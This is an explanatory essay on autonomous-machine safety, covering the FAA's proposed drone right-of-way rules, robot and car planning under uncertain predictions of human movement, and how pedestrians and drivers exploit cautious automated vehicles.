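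The drone industry was divided too. The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, wanted crewed aircraft below 500 feet to have priority only if they broadcast. At FAA listening sessions with drone makers and industry associations in January 2026, most participants favoured ADS-B or an alternative device, but some supported requiring drones to detect other aircraft. Some commenters on the proposal thought the technology for finding silent aircraft was unproven and too expensive.

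Later that month the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days, asking only about broadcasting devices and right of way. It asked which portable devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market, whether the devices could keep a pilot anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot when they stopped working. Ideally, the FAA would have known most of this before it was ready to make right of way depend on such devices.

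*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. The legal deadline was 7 December. No report of the rule's publication had appeared by 8 December, so the final wording on right of way was still unknown.

### Whether a pilot can give way to a drone

A pilot can give way only to a drone he has noticed. If he first sees it at 300 metres and the two are closing at 70 m/s, he has about four seconds before they collide. FAA guidance has long allowed 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise that they are about to collide, decide what to do and move out of the way. At 70 m/s, he would have to see the drone from 875 metres away to have that much time.

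Small drones are very hard to see from that far away. A drone one metre across at 300 metres looks a little over a third as wide as the full Moon. At 2.1 km, the distance that gives thirty seconds' warning, it is close to the smallest detail a person with normal eyesight can make out. If both aircraft are flying straight at steady speeds on a collision course, the drone stays at the same point in the windscreen and only grows larger, so there is no sideways movement to catch the pilot's eye.

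AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the kind hobbyists fly. The heaviest Part 108 drones would be much easier to see, so these figures apply best to small delivery and inspection drones. The proposal would require anti-collision lights, which the crop-dusters' association NAAA had been requesting for 12 years. Lights should help at dusk, but probably much less against a bright sky.

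The pilot can't rely on electronics either. Because of the ban on ADS-B Out, his receiver normally wouldn't show the drone. Drones do broadcast a separate signal, Remote ID, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but the FAA designed it to help police identify drones. A researcher told GAO that pilots could pick up some Remote ID beacons from far enough away to avoid the drone, but that others meeting the same standard had only a fraction of that range.

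The head of the airline pilots' union supported the ADS-B requirements in Congress's bill by arguing that "Pilots can't avoid what we can't see" (Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). This is also a good reason not to expect a crop-duster pilot to avoid a drone.

The pilot of a slower aircraft has more time to react, but cannot always steer clear. If a paraglider flying at 10 m/s and a drone flying at 20 m/s are heading straight towards each other, a pilot who spots the drone at 300 metres has ten seconds to avoid it. Paraglider pilots told the FAA that they cannot dodge a drone at short notice, even one that is electronically visible.

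A drone usually has a better chance of seeing an aeroplane than the aeroplane's pilot has of seeing the drone. Judged by width alone, an aeroplane with a ten-metre wingspan looks as large at 3 km as a one-metre drone does at 300 metres. At a closing speed of 70 m/s, detecting the aeroplane at 3 km gives the drone 43 seconds' warning. This comparison overstates the drone's advantage, because an aeroplane seen from the front is mostly thin wing, and the drone's software still has to distinguish it from a bird. Even so, the drone's operator can choose a better camera, while the pilot has to rely on eyesight.

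So the proposed duty to give way would not prevent many collisions with small drones, but it could settle who was to blame for one, and it might persuade more pilots to broadcast. As with the following-distance rules for cars, a drone could hit someone it might have avoided and still not be at fault.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that these encounters would be rare, because few crewed aircraft fly so low away from airports. AOPA disputes this, pointing to emergency flights, crop-spraying, seaplanes and power-line inspection. To settle the question, the FAA would need to know how often aircraft that broadcast nothing fly below 400 feet, but ADS-B records don't include those aircraft.

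Broadcasting would not remove the problem either. A pilot can switch on a portable device and believe that drones will keep clear, without knowing whether they receive his signal. The government tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024 and found that the signal depends on where in the cockpit the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built. These losses can multiply, so if each factor halved the signal, only an eighth of it would remain. A warning light could show that the device had failed, but it could not easily show that the engine was blocking the signal in the drone's direction. A drone able to find silent aircraft would protect the pilot even when his signal did not reach it.

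### Who pays for visibility

In the long term, the FAA wants every aircraft, including drones, to share its position electronically. It expects the first parts of such a system to be working by about 2035. ADS-B isn't suitable because drones are allowed to receive its signals but generally not to transmit them, so the FAA wants industry to develop a new two-way system.

GAO found that the FAA had not set out who would do this work or by when. The FAA's planning documents include a timeline for drone detect and avoid that runs to 2030, but they list no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had few resources and had concentrated on Part 108 and waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA define roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. GAO drew its account of pilots' and drone companies' views from about two dozen interviews, which it warns do not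 represent either group as a whole. But it based its finding about the missing plans on the FAA's documents.

Until a new system exists, someone has to pay for beacons on crewed aircraft, sensors for drones, or both. AOPA argues that drone companies should pay because they are the newcomers and because of the type and impact of the flights they want to make. It adds that pilots have already paid for many rounds of compulsory equipment and contribute to the federal aviation fund, while drone companies do not. A smaller group of commenters took a similar view, but the FAA complained that this group had not solved the practical problems others had raised with the agency's proposal.

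Fairness strongly favors putting the burden on the drone company, which creates a new danger, rather than on a glider pilot who has flown over the same valley for thirty years. But the company could pay for equipment that the glider carries. The United States has more than 200,000 registered general-aviation aircraft, by AOPA's count, and many of them already broadcast. The FAA expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025. Only some of those drones will fly beyond their operators' sight, but fitting each of those with a sensor may well cost more in total than putting beacons on the aircraft that don't already broadcast.

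In that case, the drone companies could buy the beacons. The FAA set a precedent by offering owners of small aircraft a $500 rebate towards ADS-B Out before the 2020 deadline. If every drone carried a receiver, a beacon would protect even the first pilot to use one, whereas the car-to-car radios help only when both cars have them.

Pilots can't yet buy a simple beacon for aircraft exempt from ADS-B Out. The FAA has had a standard for one, but no manufacturer had produced it when GAO did its research, partly because of the development cost. Portable ADS-B prototypes exist, but they do not meet the requirements for controlled airspace and would need approval from the Federal Communications Commission. It would be unreasonable to take away pilots' right of way for lacking equipment they can't buy.

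Money also won't persuade everyone. A pilot who refuses to broadcast to avoid being tracked won't change his mind because the beacon is free. The design of the device might persuade him. NAAA's *FAA Reopening Comment Period for UAS BVLOS* (2026) describes electronic conspicuity as a portable version of ADS-B with a shorter range that keeps its user anonymous. To keep clear of an aircraft, a drone needs its position but not the pilot's name, and a signal that reaches 5 km is enough.

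Even then, some aircraft would send no signal, because a battery had died, a police crew had switched off its transmitter or a pilot still objected. A drone company that wants to fly where such aircraft are common, such as over farmland during spraying season, should have to show that its drones can detect them. Where they are rare, the FAA could reasonably accept a weaker sensor, but it would need evidence that they are rare, and the company should pay to collect it.

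## Acting safely when a person does not behave as predicted

Once a machine has detected a person, it has to predict where she will go, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a hotel lobby while a guest walks towards the lift. The robot predicts that she will keep going and heads for the space behind her. Then she turns round because she has left her bag at the desk. Her turn is foreseeable, but a robot that guarded against every foreseeable movement would hardly get across the lobby.

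A common solution is to make the robot more cautious when its predictions start to fail. Several times a second, the software goes through a loop:

1. Predict what the person will do next, giving each possible movement a probability.
2. Compare the prediction with what she does.
3. Lower the confidence in the prediction if the two differ.
4. Widen the set of movements to guard against as confidence falls.
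5. Choose a plan that stays acceptably safe across that whole set.

If the guest then walks steadily to the desk, confidence rises and the robot can take a more direct route again.

*Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a simpler version for merging roads. The automated cars plan around the predicted paths of human drivers and replan if a driver departs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. This rule is easy to check, but it ignores smaller departures, even several in a row.

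### Calculating confidence

A more gradual method comes from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They began with a standard model from economics and cognitive science, in which people usually, but not always, do what serves them best. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

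`P(u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(u′))`

where

- `P(u)` is the probability that the person takes action `u`;
- `Q(u)` is the value of that action to her;
- `β` is the confidence parameter, which is zero or more;
- the sum covers every action `u′` that she could take.

Suppose the lift is 5 metres ahead of the guest and her next step is one metre long. In the walking model that Fisac and colleagues used, the value of a step is minus the total distance she will walk if she takes it and then goes straight to the lift. That distance is 5 metres if she steps forwards, 6.1 metres if she steps sideways and 7 metres if she steps back. If those are her only options, the formula gives these probabilities:

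| `β` | Forwards | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With a low `β` the robot has to guard against all four steps almost equally, but with a high `β` it can practically ignore three.

Researchers traditionally call `β` the rationality coefficient, as if a low value meant the person was behaving irrationally. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's movements. This interpretation is better, especially for people the designers did not have in mind. Someone who walks around a puddle the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, even though the robot's incomplete model doesn't explain her path.

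The software estimates `β` by Bayes' rule. After each action, it updates the probability `b(β)` of every candidate value:

`new b(β) = P(u | β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | β′)·b(β′)`

`P(u | β)` is the probability the model assigned to the observed action at that value of `β`. The update raises the probability of values that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

A case with only two candidates shows how fast this works. Suppose the software starts out 90% sure that its model fits the guest. She then does something to which the "fits" model gave a probability of 10% and the "does not fit" model gave 50%. The chance that the model does not fit rises from 10% to

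`(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%`

Each surprise of this size multiplies the odds of the second model by five, because the action is five times as likely under that model as under the first. The probability of the second model is about 74% after a second surprise and 93% after a third.

Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of `β` instead of two. They also gave old evidence less weight over time, so that a person who was unpredictable a minute ago is not treated as unpredictable forever. One weakness is that the formula treats every observation as separate evidence. If the software updates many times a second, a single sidestep produces a run of surprising readings, and confidence falls quickly. That mistake is fairly safe, but a few ordinary strides can restore confidence just as quickly, which is more dangerous.

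### Choosing a plan

Lower confidence in the model matters only if it changes what the robot does. In Fisac and colleagues' system, a small drone rejected any position on its route where the probability of a collision exceeded 1%. Suppose the guest has a 0.1% chance of stepping into the robot's path if the model fits and a 5% chance if it does not. At the start, the combined risk is 0.59%, so the robot can go ahead. After one surprise, the risk rises to 1.85% and the robot has to find another route, even though the model is still more likely to fit than not.

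The 1% limit applies to each moment of the route separately, so the risk over the whole route can be higher. Ten moments with independent risks of 1% would give a total risk of nearly 10%. The true total is smaller because the risks at neighbouring moments overlap, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic. They rely on the drone to change its route as the danger becomes clearer.

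Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each walk beside a simulated drone. In one set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated its confidence, `β`, almost always kept a safe distance, while drones with `β` fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to the walkers. The updating drone also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal that the drone didn't know about, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, which suits a method that assumes no cooperation. They also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

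In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to prepare for a wider range of driver intentions when predictions were uncertain, giving most weight to the nearest vehicles. On a two-lane road, their cars finished every run without a collision, compared with 91% and 94% of runs for two planners that treated predictions as certain. On a three-lane road, their cars again finished every run without a collision, compared with 96% and 98% for those two planners. An older rule-based planner also achieved 100% on both roads, so the new method's advantage over it was in speed and comfort. In aggressive traffic, the new method was slower than both planners it was compared with.

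Cheng and colleagues measure uncertainty by how evenly the prediction spreads probability across a driver's possible actions. This works if the software is unsure and its probabilities reflect that. If it gives a 99% probability to the wrong action, the measured uncertainty is low and the car prepares for little else. Comparing predictions with what the driver actually does, as in Fisac and colleagues' method, can catch this mistake.

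### The freezing robot problem

If a robot guards against too many of the movements people might make, it has nowhere left to go. A person walking at 1 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres of where she is now after three seconds, a circle of about 28 square metres. If there is one person for every 10 square metres of floor, the circles add up to nearly three times the area of the room. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied this as the freezing robot problem, in which the robot stops or makes needless detours in a crowd that a person could walk through.

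Better predictions of each person's path help only in sparse crowds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person was going, it would find no gap. A human pedestrian would keep walking, expecting the group to make room, and would move over a little herself.

Trautman built a planner that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together and favours combinations in which everyone gives way slightly. He compared planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall during busy periods. With nearly one person per square metre, the planner with mutual adjustment performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner did not assume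 people would make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. Overhead cameras helped the robots by tracking the diners, but a robot in an ordinary building would not have that help.

Mutual adjustment has a drawback, which is that bystanders must do part of the work. A blind man may not know that the robot's route requires him to move, and a woman carrying a tray of hot soup may not be able to. Other people refuse to move, and some block robots on purpose. A robot can reasonably choose a route that would work best if people cooperate, but it should not depend on their cooperation to avoid hitting someone.

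Recent trials with real people are encouraging but small. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times, often passing around ten people, and the researchers saw no significant collisions or freezing. Even a robot that collided on one crossing in ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 without a collision. A supervisor also walked with the robot, holding a handle that had to be touched for it to move, and visitors may have been making way for her. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a harder setting, an outdoor gym where people often blocked the robot and it turned aside to let them pass. This was a demonstration, so it shows that the robot can yield but not how reliably it does so. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not include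 tests at densities beyond those used in development.

### Conformal prediction

A robot can also avoid freezing by guarding only against prediction errors up to the usual size. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for finding that size. Suppose the software has predicted 99 earlier walks. For each walk, researchers record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 0.6 metres, a circle of that radius moving along the predicted path has at least a 90% chance of containing the next walker for the whole walk. In general, for `N` earlier walks and an allowed failure rate `α`, they take the error at position `(N + 1)(1 − α)`, rounded up.

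The method needs no theory of why people walk as they do, but it requires the next walk to come from the same mix as the earlier ones. Its 90% success rate is an average over all visitors. If 5% of visitors use wheelchairs, the circle can fail for every one of them and still succeed for 90% of visitors overall. An operator who wants to protect wheelchair users has to check the results for that group separately.

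Crowds also change, so *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptive version that adjusts the radius after each prediction. With a target failure rate of 10% and a step size of 10 cm, the radius grows by 9 cm whenever the person leaves the circle and shrinks by 1 cm whenever she stays inside. It settles when she leaves about one time in ten.

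Yao and colleagues trained a simulated robot to limit how far it intruded into these circles. Among 20 simulated people in a 12-metre square, it reached its goal in 96.9% of runs and collided in 2.9%. When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s, faster than anyone in training, success fell to 87.2% and collisions rose to 12.8%. Four other learned planners succeeded in only 70% to 77% of these runs. The one that reached 77% received the same estimates of uncertainty but had no limit on entering the circles, which suggests that the estimates did little good unless the robot also had to act on them. The researchers also tested their robot outdoors, but they accept that the method reduces the problem of unfamiliar behaviour without removing it.

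The robot's own actions can also make its data out of date. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), an early use of the method for robots, assumed that the robot's movements would not change what people did. But a pedestrian who strolls in front of a slow car may jump back from a fast one. If engineers collect data around a slow car and use them to justify driving faster, the data no longer describe how pedestrians will behave around the car.

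In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away as it approached. They wanted the pedestrian to stay inside the predicted region in 90% of runs. With a standard method that calibrated once, before the car changed its driving, the proportion fell to almost zero. Their method adds an allowance that grows with the size of the change in the car's plan, and it met the 90% target. These figures measure how often the prediction held, not how often the car hit the pedestrian. The allowance also depends on an estimate of how strongly people react to the car, which is much harder to obtain on a street than in a simulation.

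In the same work, a drone flew among five simulated drones that had learned to avoid collisions. Every method, including those that had failed with the pedestrian, kept the drones apart in every run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the drones' shared training. A company that tests its robots mainly among other robots could therefore miss a failure that would appear around people.

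### Keeping a backup manoeuvre ready

A backup manoeuvre lets a machine try an efficient plan without making anyone's safety depend on that plan working. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist can continually check that it could still brake and drop back behind the cyclist if an oncoming driver appears. Before the car gives up that option, it needs another, such as enough clear road to finish overtaking.

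*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with adaptive conformal prediction. The software first plans a route that may pass through the uncertain areas around people, at a penalty. It then checks the whole route against the current error bounds. If the route fails, the software checks a set of backups, which include waiting, slowing down and braking while turning, and picks the best of those that pass. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the software records that it could not certify any action as safe. The robot carries out only the first movement of the chosen plan before the process starts again.

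The researchers compared their planner with three others in simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people in a 10-metre square, with ten trials in each setting. Their robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in no more than 10%. A planner that treated the uncertain areas as completely off limits rarely collided but was far too cautious. Against a flow of eight people, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for the new planner, and its success rate fell to 0% because most trials ran out of time. Another planner, which reacted only to people's current positions, collided in every trial in the same setting.

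Ten trials are too few to distinguish a collision rate of 10% from one of 20%. In a separate comparison with eight people moving in random directions, the new planner collided in 20% of trials. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but did not report its success or collision rates.

The mathematical guarantee limits how often, in the long run, the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the chosen error rate, a term that shrinks with time, and the share of moments when the robot failed to track somebody or had no certified action. If the error rate is 5% and the robot has no certified action 20% of the time, it could be too close about a quarter of the time and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee may therefore be weak in a very dense crowd.

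### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping can be dangerous, although designers often treat it as the safe choice when everything else fails. A robot that stops in a stream of people can trip someone who is looking the other way. A drone that hovers in front of an aeroplane is still in the aeroplane's path, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Guo and colleagues rightly designed their software to treat braking as safe only if it passes the same check as any other manoeuvre.

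Hard braking can also endanger the driver behind. Suppose a human driver is following 20 metres behind an automated car, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. She takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so she needs 53 metres to stop. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. That leaves her 45 metres, and she hits it at about 36 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 40 metres and she stops nearly 7 metres short of it. When a pedestrian 60 metres ahead does something odd, the car should therefore brake early and gently. If he is 30 metres ahead and in its path, it has to brake hard, because a collision with the driver behind is likely to be less deadly than hitting him at speed.

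The car would have had more options if it had slowed down when the pedestrian first did something it had not predicted. Lowering confidence in its predictions after a small surprise is useful mainly because it gives the machine time to respond gently. Similarly, a robot in a crowd may be able to wait beside a wall if it acts before people surround it.

Records of when a system had no safe action can also help its operators. If a hospital's delivery robot repeatedly has no safe action in one corridor at lunchtime, the hospital should send it by another route or wait until the corridor is quieter.

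## Responding to people who exploit or attack the system

A car that slows down whenever someone behaves unexpectedly gives people a reason to behave unexpectedly. A pedestrian in a hurry can step into the road and count on the car to stop. She exploits the car's caution for her own gain, without meaning to damage the car. An attacker wants to damage the car, or to frighten or hurt the people in it.

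People who exploit a self-driving car and people who attack it call for different responses, because the exploiter depends on the car working properly. Better brakes make it safer for a pedestrian to step out in front of the car, but they do nothing to stop a man with a hammer. The pedestrian will also wait if waiting is little trouble, such as when the light is about to change, but an attacker who is angry with the company won't.

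Some behaviour that looks like exploitation is people using their rights. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz, where he then worked, that US law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks, but that the authorities almost never enforce it and in most places people wait for the cars. A pedestrian who starts crossing first because self-driving cars now yield to her has done nothing wrong. "Exploitation" better describes forcing a car to brake in the middle of a block, or a driver taking another car's turn at a junction.

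### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to crossing the road. The pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, but the pedestrian usually waits because she has far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car can't be drunk and obeys the law, so she can go first.

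Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 to her, being hit costs her 100 and waiting is worth nothing. If `q` is the chance that the car fails to stop, her average gain from stepping out is

`(1 − q)·1 − q·100 = 1 − 101q`

Her average payoff from stepping out is positive when `q` is below 1/101, or about 1%. If an unknown human driver fails to stop 5% of the time, she loses about 4 on average, but if a machine fails to stop once in 10,000 times, she gains about 0.99.

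A value of 100 is probably too low for the harm of a serious injury. At 10,000, a pedestrian would gain on average by stepping out only if the car failed less than about once in 10,000 times. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) chose different values in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* and got a threshold of 0.2%. Whatever the values, pedestrians gain on average by stepping out if the car is reliable enough.

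The pedestrian also has to know whether an approaching car is automated. Millard-Ball concedes that his prediction requires either recognisable automated cars or very few human drivers, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. If human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time and automated cars practically never do, the risk that an unidentified car won't stop falls below 1% only when about four-fifths of cars are automated. A pedestrian who can recognise automated cars can step out in front of one and expect it to stop, however few of them are on the road.

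Even a dependable car needs room to brake, so it can still hit someone who steps out too close. A teenager who has learned from slow robotaxis that they always stop could easily misjudge a faster one. Stepping in front of a car also puts other people at risk. Millard-Ball said that in almost all the collisions involving Google's early self-driving cars, surprised drivers had run into the back of a car that had stopped for a pedestrian.

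### Experiments on cooperation with machines

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments to test whether people treat cooperative machines worse than cooperative humans. Participants played short games for small sums of money, each with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, where a point was worth two cents, the first player could end the game immediately, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

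Of the second players, 75% chose the equal split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. They had expected humans and AI agents to be about equally trusting, so they weren't punishing the AI for seeming selfish.

The other games gave smaller differences:

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
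| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each earns the most by being selfish while the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than she would have by cooperating. The difference in Stag Hunt was small enough to be chance, which suggests that people mainly wanted the money and had little interest in beating a machine.

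Reciprocity was a new game in which one player takes a risk purely as a kindness and the other can then take everything. People who took everything from an AI felt much less guilty than people who took everything from a human.

Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi risks being hit, a danger that players in a game do not face. A robotaxi also usually has a passenger, who may arouse more sympathy than an AI agent in a game. In later rounds, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game, but the researchers did not test an AI whose losses fell on a particular person. More people cooperated in the later rounds of Chicken, partly because they had become less inclined to exploit the machine.

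The behaviour also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. The Japanese players also felt much the same about exploiting either partner, while the Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans. So a company should not assume that people in Tokyo will treat its self-driving cars the way people in Phoenix do.

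### Drivers and pedestrians near automated cars

Şahin and colleagues had 36 participants deliver pizzas across a busy street in virtual reality, with the chance to earn a small bonus. The researchers had told them that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not. They estimated that participants crossed in front of an automated car 73% of the time and a human-driven one 26% of the time.

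Participants could also signal to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. When the researchers compared only crossings with a similar risk, participants crossed 71% of the time with automated cars and 72% with human-driven ones. The researchers concluded that people responded to the lower risk, not to automation itself. That is plausible, but people who signal to a driver probably already want to cross, which would raise the 72% figure.

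This seems to conflict with the finding that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines. The most likely explanation is that guilt matters most when being selfish is safe, as it was in the money games, while pedestrians at the kerb are held back mainly by fear. If so, reminding them that there is a nurse in the back seat may achieve less than the guilt findings suggest.

Drivers appear to exploit automated cars only a little. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026) combined 24 articles covering 5,778 people and found that they drove less cooperatively around automated cars than around human-driven ones, by 0.19 standard deviations. If driving behaviour follows a bell curve, the average driver facing an automated car is less cooperative than about 58% of drivers facing a human one, compared with 50% if there were no difference. *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical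 Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) found in an online survey that drivers were more willing to take advantage of cautious vehicles, especially automated ones.

On real roads the effect is harder to find. In a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues drove a Cadillac around Maryland freeways in 2019, sometimes with "self-driving" signs and sometimes without (*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, 2026). About 12% of following drivers tailgated the car when it had signs, compared with 11% when it had none. Among drivers who moved into its lane, 13% cut in very close with the signs and 12% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a rise of a few percentage points. Freeways also offer few of the opportunities to take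 advantage of a self-driving car that drivers have at a four-way stop.

Accounts from cities with robotaxis suggest that some people have learned to exploit the cars' caution, but they are mostly anecdotes and don't show how many people do it. An Austin woman said in a TikTok video that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows it will stop (InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*). Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, reports that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that a robotaxi will yield even when it has the right of way, but it gives no figures.

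### Whether people will change as the cars become common

The most important unknown is what people will do after years of living with automated cars. Jenness and colleagues point out that most of the Maryland drivers had probably never encountered one before. Şahin and colleagues tried to imitate long experience by telling participants in advance how the cars behave, but that is different from having seen robotaxis stop many times.

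Exploitation could become more or less common over time. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* found more cooperation in recent studies, perhaps because drivers are getting used to the cars, or only because researchers have changed their methods. But exploitation may spread by imitation. In the virtual street, participants crossed 38% of the time when alone and 74% when another pedestrian set off with them.

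Simulation can't yet settle how drivers will exploit automated vehicles. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators usually give the surrounding drivers simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and that the older rule-based models struggle to reproduce how people adapt. Replayed drivers can't learn that a robotaxi always lets them in, because their behavior is fixed by the recording.

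Robotaxi companies could directly measure changes in how often people exploit their cars. The cars' sensors can detect when someone steps out in front of a car or takes its turn, so a company could publish the monthly number of such events per thousand junctions in the same neighbourhoods. It would also have to report changes to its software. Some Austin residents said on Reddit that Waymos had become more aggressive, and if that is true, a fall in exploitation there might reflect the cars' behaviour more than the public's.

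### Why the car cannot threaten to hit people

In the crossing game, the obvious way to make pedestrians wait is to make the car less likely to stop. Human drivers unintentionally make pedestrians wait today because they might not stop, a danger that Changing Lanes calls a "latent deterrent". A company could restore this deterrent by programming its cars to occasionally keep going.

The threat of being hit would deter only people who understood it. It would not stop a child chasing a ball, a drunk man, or someone who never saw the car. Suppose 1,000 such people still step out in a city each day. At the 1% failure rate needed to deter everyone else, the cars would hit about ten of them daily. Even a deliberate jaywalker doesn't deserve a broken leg for delaying a passenger by eight seconds. The rules discussed earlier also forbid this deterrent, because a careful and competent driver does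 not run people over to deter others.

A less brutal response is to bluff. The car could drive as if it might not stop, and then always stop. Şahin and colleagues mention a proposal for cars that intrude mildly on pedestrians' space without creating a serious risk of a crash. But regular pedestrians would soon learn that the car always stops, so the people most likely to be frightened would be those who weren't exploiting it, such as an old man crossing slowly, who might step back and fall.

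### Discouraging exploitation without violence

**More assertive driving** can still help where the car has priority. The car can take its turn promptly at a four-way stop and edge forward to signal that it is about to go, provided that it stops if someone else goes first. This removes the long hesitation that the Austin driver was using. The approach has limits because companies would be tempted to compete to make their cars more assertive. Millard-Ball warns that automated cars may cut in front of one another because each can rely on the other to brake, and that this could make congestion worse.

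**Unmarked vehicles** would leave people unsure whether an approaching car was automated. Some companies have run trials with unmarked cars to prevent bullying, according to Şahin and colleagues. Unmarked cars may also be safer, because long glances away from the road raise the risk of a crash. In the Maryland experiment, about 30% of passing drivers looked at the labelled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the unlabelled one. Some of that was due to novelty, which will wear off.

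Hiding that a car is automated discourages exploitation only by keeping pedestrians afraid of being hit. It also leaves pedestrians who are waiting to cross seeking eye contact with a driver who isn't there. Karpus and colleagues (2021) add that if people can't tell humans from machines, they may start treating humans as badly as they treat machines. Clearly marking automated cars might stop a pedestrian from mistaking an ordinary car for a robotaxi and stepping out in front of it. The case for marking seems stronger, although Jenness and colleagues regard the question as open.

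Street design can separate people from the cars or give them less reason to step into the road. Millard-Ball describes a future in which planners remove crosswalks and put fences along the pavement. That would keep traffic moving, but pedestrians would have to take detours so that robotaxi passengers arrived sooner. He prefers streets built around pedestrians, with cars dropping people off at the edge of the busiest districts. Changing Lanes describes automated-only main roads around slow neighbourhoods, but says they would take too long to build in existing cities. Separation is easier in the air, where there are no shop fronts, and Karpus has argued for keeping humans and machines apart there (Amsterdam Drone Week's *Can man and machine work together?* (2023)).

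A cheaper change is to shorten the wait at crossings. Few people will step in front of a moving car to save five seconds.

**Penalties** seem to work when people expect them. In the virtual street, participants crossed 16% of the time when a police officer was present, compared with 38% when they were alone. In theory, a fine needn't be large or frequent to deter people. If a pedestrian saves 20 seconds and values her time at $18 an hour, she gains ten cents, so a $50 fine outweighs the gain if she expects to be caught more than once in 500 crossings. But Changing Lanes lists Virginia, Denver, California and New York City among the places that have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020, largely because police were abusing their power to stop people.

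**Recording and reporting offenders** would make getting caught almost certain, since robotaxis already film their surroundings. This is fairly easy to justify for drivers, because taking another car's turn is already an offence and a number plate identifies the vehicle without identifying everyone on the pavement. Pedestrians have no number plates, so a city would need facial recognition to fine them.

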